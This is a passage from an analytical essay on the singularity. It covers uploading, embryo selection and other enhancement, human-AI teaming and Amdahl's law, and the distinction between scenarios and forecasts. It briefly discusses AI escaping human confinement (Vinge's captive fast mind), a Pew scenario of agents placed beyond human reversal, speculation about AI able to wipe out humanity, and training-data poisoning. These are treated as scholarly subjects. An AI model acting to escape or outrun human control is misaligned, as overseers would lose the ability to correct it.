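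In the other argument, surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one month's operation kills him. If none does, the fully artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. The surgeons could also work over days, minutes or seconds, and the fastest version would hardly differ from a sudden upload. A pessimist who thinks a sudden upload kills Dave can therefore conclude that gradual replacement kills him too, only more slowly. Small steps can also add up to a change that no single step makes, as when someone removes a heap of sand grain by grain.

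Philosophers disagree about what a person is. Eric Olson holds that people are animals, and an animal can't become a program, however gradual the process. On psychological theories, Dave survives if his memories and character continue in the right way. But two perfect copies would both meet that condition, and they can't both be Dave, because they are distinct from each other. Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that identity isn't what matters. If someone continues Dave's mental life, Dave has most of what he had reason to want, even if there is no answer to whether that person is Dave. Hanson's ems would need a similar attitude, since many would be short-lived copies made for one task. He expects them to see ending such a copy as more like forgetting an afternoon than dying.

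Chalmers was unsure about sudden uploading and much more comfortable with the gradual kind. But Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap relies on slicing up a dead brain, because they judged that scanning a living one would be much harder. Gradual replacement would need devices that could learn what each living neuron does and take over from it, and surgery that left the patient unharmed at every stage. The first people offered an upload would therefore probably be offered the sudden kind.

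## Whether enhanced people could keep pace with machines

An emulated person could think faster by moving to faster hardware. People who would rather keep their living brains hope to merge with machines instead of competing with them. This idea joins the two strands of the singularity scenario by making human enhancement the answer to thinking machines. Its best-known advocates don't all mean the same thing by merging.

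Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence would be easier than building AI, though not clearly safer, and he valued it as a way for people to take part in the change. He thought that in the best possible singularity, humans would become their own successors. He also expected progress in either amplification or AI to help the other.

Kurzweil goes further in *The Singularity Is Near*, writing that there will be "no distinction, post-Singularity, between human and machine". He expects the artificial part of a person's mind to eventually do most of the thinking. He still calls the result human because he regards the urge to reach beyond present limits as the defining trait of our species.

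Musk's case for brain implants is defensive. When he presented Neuralink's plans in 2019, he said that AI would leave people behind even if it turned out benign, and that a fast enough implant would let them "go along for the ride". That is a modest ambition, since people might keep up with AI without controlling it.

### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection is the biological method with the clearest numerical estimates. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic creates several embryos, reads their DNA and transfers the one with the highest polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) calculates how many IQ points this could add.

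Shulman and Bostrom assumed that the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, compared with 15 for IQ across the population. This is correct if additive genetic effects account for half of the variation in IQ and half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings, because 15 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the embryo with the highest predicted IQ out of ten adds about 11.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the calculation, compares this gain to the difference between a clerical job and a professional one.

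A real score captures much less than the whole genetic half. If it explains a share R² of the variation in IQ, the expected gain is roughly

gain = m × 15 × √(R²/2),

where m is 1.16 for the best of five embryos and 1.54 for the best of ten. In the table, the middle column gives Shulman and Bostrom's figures, and the last column applies the formula to a score that explains 4 per cent of the variation.

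| Selection | Ideal score (IQ points) | Score explaining 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 2 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 | 3.3 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 | 5.3 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 | 6.9 |
| Best of 10, for five generations | Below 65 | Not calculated |
| Best of 10, for ten generations | Below 130 | Not calculated |

The scores of 2019 achieved about four per cent. In *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) simulated embryos from the genomes of real people and applied the scores then available. The average gain was about 2.5 points with five embryos, a typical number for an IVF cycle. With ten, it was about three points, as the Genetic Literacy Project reported.

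Individual results vary widely around even these averages. In large families with about ten children each, the child with the highest genetic score for height grew up to be the tallest in only a quarter of cases, according to Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper*, and genetic scores predict height much better than IQ. The scores are also worse at predicting differences between siblings than between strangers, and considerably less accurate in people without European ancestry. Parents who select for several traits at once get less of each. A genetic tendency towards higher IQ is also correlated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism, so a couple might unknowingly select for those too.

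Better data have raised the estimates since then, though not to the 2014 level. The newsletter post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the upper bound at about 6 points from ten embryos, less than the 8-point difference it gives between one person's results on two tests. According to a reader's comment in Aporia Magazine, the online calculator of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, gives about 7 points. That figure is second-hand and comes from a seller, but it isn't absurd, because the formula gives the same gain for a polygenic score that explains 18 per cent of the variation.

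All these estimates assume that the chosen embryo becomes a child, which often doesn't happen. When Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, allowed for losses during IVF in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the gain from using the best score available in 2016 fell from about 3 points to between 0.39 and 0.68. No one has compared the predictions with results in adults who were selected this way as embryos. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, notes that most of the evidence comes from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. In May 2026, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reported that fertility clinics did not offer the method as standard care and that professional societies considered it unready.

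### Twenty-five years a round

Whether enhanced people could keep pace with machines depends more on the delay than on the size of the gain. A child conceived in 2027 might start independent research in about 2053. If a new AI model takes three months to train, developers could go through a hundred rounds of improvement in that time. *SRG 4*, an online reading group's notes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without any selection. Selecting embryos with the genetic scores available in 2019 would therefore have added about as much per generation as that rise added per decade.

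Shulman and Bostrom also described a faster method, iterated embryo selection. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm in six months or less, combine these into new embryos, and repeat. This would make human reproduction something like Chalmers's extendible method, up to the limit set by the available genes. Ten cycles would take about five years. The resulting people would still need twenty years or more to grow up and be educated, so a programme that began in 2030 would produce its first researchers around 2060.

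Nobody can begin iterated embryo selection in people yet. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* identifies the main obstacle as making eggs and sperm from embryonic stem cells. Katsuhiko Hayashi and colleagues bred mice from such eggs in 2012, but doing it safely in people is much harder. The programme would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, which would leave the children less closely related to the parents who raised them. It is also unclear what an IQ 130 points above average would mean, because the tests rank people against one another and nobody has had a verifiable score that high. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* concluded that ordinary selection would probably have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years, while selection combined with eggs and sperm made from stem cells could bring very large changes.

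A commenter on SRG 4 rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine", so that ultraintelligent people would produce even better people. Another commenter objected that no one person could master every field at once, because nobody has enough time to study it all or enough memory to hold it. If the loop did work as well as Good's, and each round brought a 10 per cent gain, a hundredfold increase would take 49 rounds. That would take over 1,200 years at 25 years a round, or about 12 years at three months a round.

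Enhanced people might also use their extra intelligence to build better machines, which would help them understand AI but do nothing to close the gap between them and the machines. Some members of the reading group hoped enhanced people would use their intelligence to make AI safe, but one of these members pointed out that smarter people can also have more dangerous ideas.

### What stimulants do

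Drugs work within the hour, but their effects on healthy people are small and don't accumulate from one dose to the next. In 2020, Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of single doses in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved cognitive test results by about a fifth of a standard deviation and modafinil by about an eighth, while dextroamphetamine had no clear overall effect.

The drugs appear less helpful on harder problems. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers a packing puzzle that involved choosing the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. On any of these three drugs, people spent longer and tried more moves than on a placebo, but the sets they chose were worth less. The drugs appear to have made people try harder but less effectively. None of this evidence suggests that the drugs could produce greater-than-human intelligence.

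### The arithmetic of waiting for a person

In Musk's version, an enhanced person works together with a machine, so the pair, rather than the person alone, would have to keep up with a machine that works unaided.

Thorstad's bottleneck argument has a general form called Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the point about parallel processors in 1967. Let h be the share of the original working time that only a person can do, and let machines speed up the rest by a factor k. The whole job then speeds up by

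S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

| Time that needs a person | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

If a project takes 100 hours and ten of them need a person, machines that work 100 times as fast can do the other 90 hours' work in 54 minutes. The project then takes 10.9 hours, and the machines are idle for 92 per cent of that time. Even faster machines would save at most another 54 minutes.

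Enhancing the person helps a great deal, which is the best argument for Musk's plan. If an implant or a drug made the person five times as fast at everything, the same project would take 2.9 hours, but a machine that needed no person would finish in one hour. As machines improve, the remaining human steps take up more of the total time, so the person has to keep getting faster to avoid falling further behind. An implant that only speeds up communication wouldn't reduce the time spent thinking.

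One way around the limit is for one person to review many projects in turn while the machines work on the others. Another is for several people to divide the decisions between them. More projects then get finished per week, but each still takes at least as long as its human steps. These methods help least when each result determines what comes next, as when one AI model designs its successor.

The arrangement is hard to picture as a partnership if the machine thinks far faster than the person. Vinge imagined a captive mind that thought a million times faster than its masters, and argued that they could never confine it. If a machine with that advantage in speed had to wait one minute for its partner to answer a question, the wait would seem to the machine like nearly two years.

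### What happened to the chess teams

Speed would matter less if a person's contribution made the result much better. For a time, chess seemed to show that it did.

In 1993, Vinge proposed tournaments for teams of people and programs. Garry Kasparov organised a match of this kind in León, Spain, in 1998, a year after he lost to Deep Blue. He and Veselin Topalov each played with a computer's help, and they drew 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. Access to the same kind of help had removed most of the difference between them.

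In 2005, an online chess tournament let people and computers team up in any combination. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who ran three ordinary computers and were good at choosing which positions to examine more deeply. They beat grandmasters who were using strong computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a computer and a better process could beat a strong computer alone, or a strong player with a computer and a worse process.

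Writers on work and technology repeated this story for years, but engines kept improving, including at the long-range planning that people had supplied. Correspondence players are still allowed to use engines and have days to think about each move, yet nearly all top games now end in draws. This may be because people have nothing left to add, or because both sides play so well that a small human contribution can no longer win a game. Either way, people clearly strengthened the team for only about two decades at most.

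### Experiments with people and AI

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

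The average includes gains from combining people with AI when the people outperformed the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI outperformed people. Decision-making tasks tended to show losses. Tasks that involved creating something, such as text, looked more promising, though far fewer experiments had tested them.

A person who can overrule an AI system can make its results worse. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right and a doctor overrules it in 15 cases. If the system was wrong in four of those and the doctor corrects all four, the doctor has replaced 11 right diagnoses with wrong ones, and the total falls from 90 to 83. A doctor who is less accurate than the system overall can still be useful, but only if the doctor is right more often than the system in the cases where they disagree. People aren't good at judging when they are more likely than the system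 to be right.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most of them used AI much weaker than today's. Newer trials have had similar results. In a trial that Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2025, 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with ordinary reference sources, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

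Andrew Bean and colleagues found a much larger loss in a trial published in 2026. They asked 1,298 members of the British public to work out what might be wrong with a patient in a written scenario. Given the scenario directly, language models named a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models named one less than 35 per cent of the time, which was no better than people without them. Much of the gap arose because users left out details and models offered a mixture of good and bad suggestions. The participants were laypeople using models from 2024. A better interface might recover some of the loss, but it could at most bring users up to the level of the model.

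AI research is still largely a field where people contribute something the machines lack. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering but produced papers that experts rejected, and Anthropic's staff still choose the goals. According to Vaccaro's results, a team of humans and machines should do best under these conditions. The team's advantage did not last in chess, and how long it lasts in AI research depends on how much the machines improve.

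### Goals, judgement and who counts as keeping up

A defender of the merger claim can reply that people could choose the goals and judge the results while machines do the rest of the thinking, as the owner of a company directs engineers whose work she couldn't do herself. Vinge suggested something similar when he asked for decision software in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user. Setting a goal once a month takes almost none of the working time, so by Amdahl's law it would hardly slow the combined system.

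Judging results is more demanding. Someone who can't follow a proof or a chip design has to trust another machine's assessment of it or wait to see whether it works. Waiting may be acceptable for a chip, but with a successor AI system, people may discover a problem too late. Reviewing fewer results saves time but gives a person less control.

Competition adds pressure to drop the human step. Vinge thought every advance in automation gave such a compelling advantage that banning it would only ensure someone else got it first. A company that waits ten hours for approval will lose to one that doesn't, unless the approval prevents expensive mistakes or the law requires it of both. Rules could reserve a role for people, as they do on juries, but people would then keep that role without needing implants.

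Kurzweil's defenders can answer that it is a mistake to compare enhanced people with machines, because in his picture the machine is part of the person. Someone might want an artificial cortex to live longer, understand more, or take part in a civilisation that would otherwise be closed to them, and be content to think more slowly than the fastest minds.

Those are good reasons to merge, but they don't show that the person keeps up. If enhancement multiplies someone's intelligence a millionfold, as Kurzweil expects, the living brain supplies about a millionth of the total. If the artificial part has to wait for the brain, the whole mind is held to something near human speed. Otherwise, the artificial part works much as a separate machine would. Vinge saw the difficulty in the outcome he considered best. He thought a mind that grew for long enough would contain everything the original was,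 but he wondered what fellow feeling it could still have for that original.

Musk's version of the claim therefore fails on present evidence, since no known enhancement of a living brain is improving nearly as fast as AI. Kurzweil's version holds only if the machine's achievements count as the person's own. Vinge's version holds up best in the ordinary form he described in 1993, in which people and good machines together do things that neither could do alone, and this partnership may produce the first superhuman intelligence. Researchers at the AI companies already work this way, without implants, but no evidence suggests that their help would still be necessary once superhuman intelligence existed.

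## How a conditional scenario differs from a forecast

Each part of the singularity scenario is conditional. If better AI adds to research faster than new ideas get harder to find, progress explodes. If a scan captures enough of a person's brain, a program based on it can behave as that person would. Someone can accept both statements without expecting either outcome, because the conditions may never be met.

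### Scenarios, projections and forecasts

Herman Kahn, who had studied nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, did much to make scenarios a standard planning tool. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener defined them as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and to the points where people make decisions. The Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios*, the chapter on method, calls plausibility "a great virtue" but warns planners against considering only the most probable behaviour, because real events often look implausible beforehand and sometimes afterwards. By this standard, an unlikely scenario can still be a good one. *American Scientist* (1998) quotes Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind the study, as saying that its aim was to sketch "alternative futures", the likely results of different choices.

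Climate scientists have to be especially careful with these words because governments act on their work. The Openmod Initiative, a group of energy modellers, reproduces the 2014 definition of a scenario by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC): a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change. A scenario is neither a prediction nor a forecast. The IPCC (2014) calls its baseline scenarios "counterfactual constructions" because they show what emissions would be if governments adopted no further climate policies.

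A projection is a model's output when a scenario supplies the inputs. A climate prediction is an estimate of how the climate will develop, usually with probabilities attached. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms* quotes the IPCC's later definitions of both. Chan and colleagues' figure of 17 months to a tenfold speed-up is a projection in this sense. It is what the growth equation implies for certain values of λ and β once AI does all the research, and it doesn't include a date for when AI will do so.

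The word "forecast" has never been used uniformly. According to *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity*, the planner Erich Jantsch in 1967 reserved it for probabilistic statements made with relatively high confidence. Today forecasters also publish probabilities of 5 per cent, and these still count as forecasts.

| Term | The claim | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | These events could follow from these assumptions | The steps contradict one another or wouldn't follow |
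| Projection | With these inputs, the model gives this result | The inputs turn out as assumed, but the result doesn't |
| Conditional forecast | If A happens, C has this probability | In cases where A happens, C is much more or less frequent than stated |
| Forecast | C has this probability, usually by a date | C is much more or less frequent than stated |

Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Shell, described how the company used scenarios in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). In the early 1970s, Shell's managers expected the supply of cheap oil to keep growing smoothly. Wack's team found that this would require three "miracles". Explorers would have to find enough oil in every region at once, the producing countries would have to pump it as fast as customers wanted, and a system with no spare capacity would have to run without interruption by war or accident.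 Before the oil crisis of October 1973, managers who saw this list could judge for themselves how safe their expectation was.

Wack also did some forecasting. He separated what was uncertain from what earlier events had already determined. He compared the determined events to floods on the Ganges, which anyone can predict within days of heavy rain in the upper basin. His team thought that some disruption of the oil market was already determined in this way. A single document can therefore contain both scenarios and forecasts, and readers need to know which sentences are forecasts.

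### From a condition to a probability

The rule that connects the two is

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not A) × P(not A),

where P stands for probability. Let A be "AI does all AI research by 2035" and let C be "AI progress becomes ten times as fast". Suppose that C is 90 per cent likely if A happens and 2 per cent likely if it doesn't. Someone who gives A a 10 per cent chance should give C about 11 per cent. Someone who gives A 80 per cent should give C about 72 per cent. They agree completely about the conditional, and one of them expects the speed-up while the other doesn't.

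Because of the second term, an improbable A makes C improbable only if C has no other likely cause. For example, showing that one route to superhuman intelligence is improbable doesn't by itself show that superhuman intelligence is improbable.

When people argue about the singularity, they need to read "if A, then C" as a conditional forecast, which is an estimate of how often C happens in the cases where A does. In elementary logic, the same sentence is false only when A is true and C is false. On that reading, anyone who gives A a 1 per cent chance must give the whole sentence at least a 99 per cent chance, whatever C is, so "if AI does all AI research by next Tuesday, the Moon will turn green" is almost certainly true.

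A condition can also be easy to miss when it appears in a qualifying phrase. Chalmers's "absent defeaters" is a condition of his argument, so anyone who turns the argument into a forecast has to estimate the chance that no war, ban or loss of interest intervenes.

### Adding up conditions and routes

Suppose that an explosion through self-improving software needs five things. AI has to do all of AI research, the returns ratio has to be high enough, computing power for experiments must not run short, software must have room to improve a great deal, and no defeater may intervene. If each is 80 per cent likely given that the ones before it hold, the chance of all five is

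0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33.

The full scenario will probably not happen, even though each of its five steps is probable. Its probability also depends heavily on the estimate for each step. If each step has a 95 per cent chance, the full scenario has a 77 per cent chance, but if each has a 60 per cent chance, that falls to 8 per cent.

The probability of each step should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, which forecasters often forget. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One surprise proves little about a 2 per cent estimate, but the method was flawed, because a candidate who survives the first three stages is stronger than he had seemed and should get better than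 even odds at the fourth. Similarly, if machines already do all AI research, many present doubts about what machines can do have turned out to be wrong, so the later steps need new estimates. A sceptic can also make almost anything look very unlikely by dividing it into twenty steps and giving each 80 per cent, which yields about 1 per cent.

Alternative routes to an outcome make it more likely. If thinking machines, enhanced living brains and brain emulation each had an independent 30 per cent chance of producing superhuman intelligence, the chance that all three fail would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34. The chance that at least one succeeds would therefore be about 66 per cent, even though each would probably fail.

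Vinge argued this informally in 1993, when he gave the existence of several routes as a reason for confidence that the event would occur. The argument is sound within limits, but the routes aren't independent. A nuclear war would stop all of them, and so would a law of nature that kept any mind from going far beyond the human level. To see how much this matters, suppose that each of three routes needs five conditions, each with a probability of 80 per cent, and that some of the five are common to all three routes.

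| Conditions the routes share | Chance that at least one route succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One | 64% |
| Two | 57% |
| Three | 49% |
| Four | 41% |
| All five | 33% |

In the last row, three routes give no better chance of success than one. But one route overtaking another doesn't lower these figures. If AI arrives first and everyone loses interest in emulation, fewer routes succeed, but at least one still does.

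Extra routes also add little when one is much more likely than the others. If thinking machines had a 50 per cent chance by some date, and enhancement and emulation had independent chances of 5 and 2 per cent, the total would be about 53 per cent. These unequal chances are closer to the real situation than three equal ones, given how slowly implants, embryo selection and brain mapping are advancing. For the next few decades, then, the total depends mostly on the chain of conditions for AI. The case for adding up routes becomes stronger only over a century or more.

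### How an "if" turns into a "will"

People can judge a sequence of events to be more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would then follow. The second probability can't be higher, because it requires an invasion as well as the suspension. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

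Tversky and Kahneman, who published the result in 1983, called this the conjunction fallacy. Adding a cause makes a story more coherent, and people mistake the coherence for probability. But each forecaster saw only one version, so the invasion may have reminded the second group of a route to a breakdown that the first group hadn't considered. In that case, the first group's estimate was too low. Detail in a scenario can therefore be useful if it leads readers to raise their estimate of the general outcome, but it misleads them if they end up thinking the specific story is more likely than that outcome. A story about an AI company's breakthrough, with named characters and a month-by-month plot, is always less likely to come true than "some company makes a breakthrough", even if it is easier to picture.

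In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann described a second error, which he called "foreshortening the conditional". A writer begins with a possible development and continues with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, a writer might argue that if brains can be joined to machines, machines will read private thoughts, so society must protect mental privacy. By the end of the sentence, the writer is treating the improbable "if" as a fact that people must deal with. Nordmann was criticising the ethics of nanotechnology, but his examples include machine intelligence and links between brains and computers.

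The worst case Nordmann found concerned ageing. It is reasonable to ask whether withholding immortality would be murder if doctors could provide it, but some advocates had gone on to treat anyone who questioned the research as complicit in murder, however remote its success. He contrasted this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water if global warming continues. People responded to that warning by first asking whether the trend was real and what could stop it, rather than going straight to the ethics of living under the sea.

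Nordmann cites the minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces, which reported that users could send 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or five letters, a minute four years later. At "a similar rate of progress", according to the minutes, the devices might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Speech at 160 words a minute is about 800 letters a minute. If progress meant multiplying by 20 every four years, users would have reached that speed around 2013. If it meant adding the same number of letters each year, they would need nearly 670 years. The "if" in the forecast was therefore undefined as well as unproven. By 2023, the best implants had reached about half the speed of speech. The workshop was therefore too optimistic about the date, but Nordmann was too pessimistic about the technology, since he had doubted that any trend led from concentrating on a letter to something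 like speech.

Vinge's 1993 paper turns a conditional claim into a forecast. He concedes that machine sapience may prove impractical, then writes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competition would defeat any ban. A few paragraphs later, he drops the condition and calls the Singularity's coming "an inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible. But his argument about competition addresses only whether people would hold back, not whether superhuman intelligence is possible.

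Nordmann also accused Nick Bostrom of reversing the burden of proof. Bostrom had argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann read this as an inference from "nobody can rule it out" to "it is as likely as not". That inference would be a mistake, but the quoted sentence supports only the weaker conclusion that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI by then. Given how far AI has since come, Bostrom's advice also looks better now than Nordmann's impatience with it. Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who answered Nordmann, took a middle position. He thought speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, as long as those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are offering and don't pass it off as applied ethics.

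### Prophecy and preparation

Karl Popper made a similar distinction in a 1948 lecture, *Prediction and Prophecy in the Social Sciences*. Ordinary scientific predictions are conditional. For example, water in a kettle will boil if someone heats it enough. A prophecy is a prediction without the condition. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without any "if", but only because the solar system is isolated from outside interference and repeats itself. Popper argued that human history is neither isolated nor repetitive, so nobody can derive its long-term course from scientific laws. He later added that people can't predict the growth of their own knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean already having made it.

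He had a related complaint about trends, which applies directly to Kurzweil. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and believers in historical destiny forget to ask what those conditions are. World population, for example, followed a hyperbola only while the conditions behind that growth lasted.

Popper's contrast is too sharp if it forbids all unconditional claims about society. Demographers forecast next year's births quite well, and a forecaster who gives an event a 30 per cent chance can allow for many conditions without listing them. His argument is much stronger over long periods and for events without precedent. A singularity would be far from ordinary experience and would happen at most once.

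People may need to act on a scenario even if they can't turn it into a good forecast. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that much of the useful preparation would waste little if the explosion never comes and would be enormously valuable if it does. They write that waiting for certainty would mean waiting too long, just as it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door.

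Preparing for an intelligence explosion requires some estimate of how likely one is, but not a confident forecast. If a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm in an explosion, it is worth taking when the chance of an explosion is above 2 per cent. At one chance in a thousand, it would waste money. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think an intelligence explosion is more likely than not this century, so they aren't relying on tiny chances.

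They also move openly from scenario to forecast in their paper. They begin with a thought experiment in which the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 all happen in ten years. The bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. This part is only a scenario, meant to show what happens when decisions can't speed up along with technology. They then claim that AI is likely to cause an acceleration of this size and offer separate evidence, chiefly that the total intellectual work AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total.

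The insurance argument doesn't apply to everything they propose. It supports research on the legal status of digital minds, which is cheap and harmless. But they also suggest starting the explosion earlier, so that the change is spread over more years and its fastest phase is gentler. If they are wrong about how that would work, it would bring the danger sooner. Nordmann would add that attention is scarce, and that time spent on a remote future is taken away from technologies already in use. His objection is weakest against scenarios that call for cheap measures useful in many different futures.

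### The claim that nobody can foresee the aftermath

Vinge thought forecasting becomes impossible once minds surpass our own. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) calls events after the singularity as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". In 1993 he wrote that he had only analogies for what would come a month or two after it. Yet the same paper discusses human extinction, immortality, and human-like minds serving as components of larger ones. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of the 2007 talk, he said that what lay beyond the singularity was unknowable, but also that he doubted AI would exterminate people, because it would be wise enough to keep them as a backup. In reply to a question, he said that "about four hours" would pass between AI being able to kill everyone and being wise enough not to.

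Nobody can consistently call the aftermath of the singularity unknowable and also promise paradise or ruin. If people can't know anything about what follows, they have no more reason to expect immortality than extinction, and no reason to think the two equally likely.

A weaker version of Vinge's claim still holds. Someone who knows nothing about the outcome can list extinction as a possibility, as Vinge did in 1993, but can't assign it a probability. People can also know some things about a mind they can't match. An amateur can't predict a chess engine's next move but can predict that the engine will win, because its goal is known and its skill isn't in doubt. Physical limits would also apply to a superintelligence. Predicting a good or bad outcome therefore requires further premises about what the machines would want and who would control them, and each premise is another condition whose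 probability has to be multiplied into the forecast. Vinge's guess that AI would keep people as a backup, for example, depends on AI valuing its own survival and seeing people as useful to it.

In his 2007 talk, Vinge asked what the future would look like without a singularity. He imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which nobody works out how to write software that makes full use of the hardware. Large projects collapse, demand for faster chips falls, and Moore's law ends before it reaches any physical limit. In 2040, enthusiasts in retirement homes are still asking where the singularity is.

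Vinge then sketched three longer futures. In "A Return to MADness", named after the doctrine of mutually assured destruction, countries under environmental stress return to nuclear confrontation, and civilisation ends in a single afternoon. In "The Golden Age", population settles at around three billion, education spreads, and people who stay young for centuries take a personal interest in the distant future. In "The Wheel of Time", disasters and recoveries alternate, and archaeologists become important because they can recover lost tools. Vinge feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the Golden Age. He recommended settlements beyond Earth as the best hope for long-term survival, partly because humanity has run only one experiment so far and has nothing to compare it with.

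Vinge still regarded the singularity as "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome". This compares only futures without a catastrophe, though people often quote it as a forecast. Suppose catastrophe has a 40 per cent chance. Suppose also that, without one, the singularity has a 40 per cent chance and two other futures have 30 per cent each. The singularity is then the most likely non-catastrophic outcome, but its total probability is 24 per cent. Vinge didn't publish figures like these, but in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) he said the singularity was "not at all a sure thing".

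### When a survey presents a scenario as a prediction

A survey from the same period shows how easily the two are confused. Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet II* (2006) asked internet experts and other interested people about a scenario under the heading "Prediction". In the scenario, by 2020 automated agents have cut people so completely out of activities such as surveillance and security that the resulting dangers go unrecognised until nobody can reverse them, and change continues to accelerate. The researchers said they wrote it to provoke discussion, not to describe the likeliest future. About 42 per cent of respondents agreed with it and 54 per cent disagreed.

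The scenario's text joins at least four claims, and respondents reacted to different ones, so those percentages are not a probability. Many engineers objected to the words "impossible to reverse". Fred Baker, who chaired the Internet Society's board, wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until one could stop people from pulling its plug. Sociologists and officials more often responded to the general drift towards dependence on machines. Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, disagreed because, she said, people always have control, but added that she could also agree because they so often give it up. Some respondents compared the scenario to *The Matrix* or *The Terminator*, so they may have been judging how much it resembled a film.

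Only a few people gave answers that anyone could score. Arent Greve, a Norwegian professor, expected a milder version and put its chance at about 30 per cent. The scenario itself was nearly impossible to score, because it described a 2020 in which no danger had been recognised, so the absence of a recognised danger that year would not have counted against it.

Kerry Kelley, who worked for an internet company, gave a different kind of reason. He took the question itself as a sign that it would not happen, since people who worry about a danger take steps against it.

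### Scenarios that change what happens

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the Prague philosopher Petr Jedlička turns Kelley's thought into a theory. He defines a social singularity as a break in social life caused by the expectation that the technological singularity is approaching. People behave as if the threshold were near or inevitable, and their reaction becomes strong enough to redirect AI development. The social break could then come years before the technical one, or instead of it. In his view, the idea of a singularity can therefore become self-defeating. He points to early signs of resistance, including strikes over AI in the creative industries, hunger strikes, and attempts to poison training data.

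A forecast can also fulfil itself. Jedlička uses the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and withdraw their money. Nordmann makes the same point about Moore's law, which chip companies came close to meeting because they used it as a schedule. A government that believes a rival is about to build superintelligence may start a crash programme, giving the rival a reason to start one too. Foresight for Development reports a milder version from business planning. Readers treated the "surprise-free" scenario in a set as the prediction and based their decisions on it, although Kahn had remarked that the biggest surprise would be for it to come true. Some planners therefore stopped including one.

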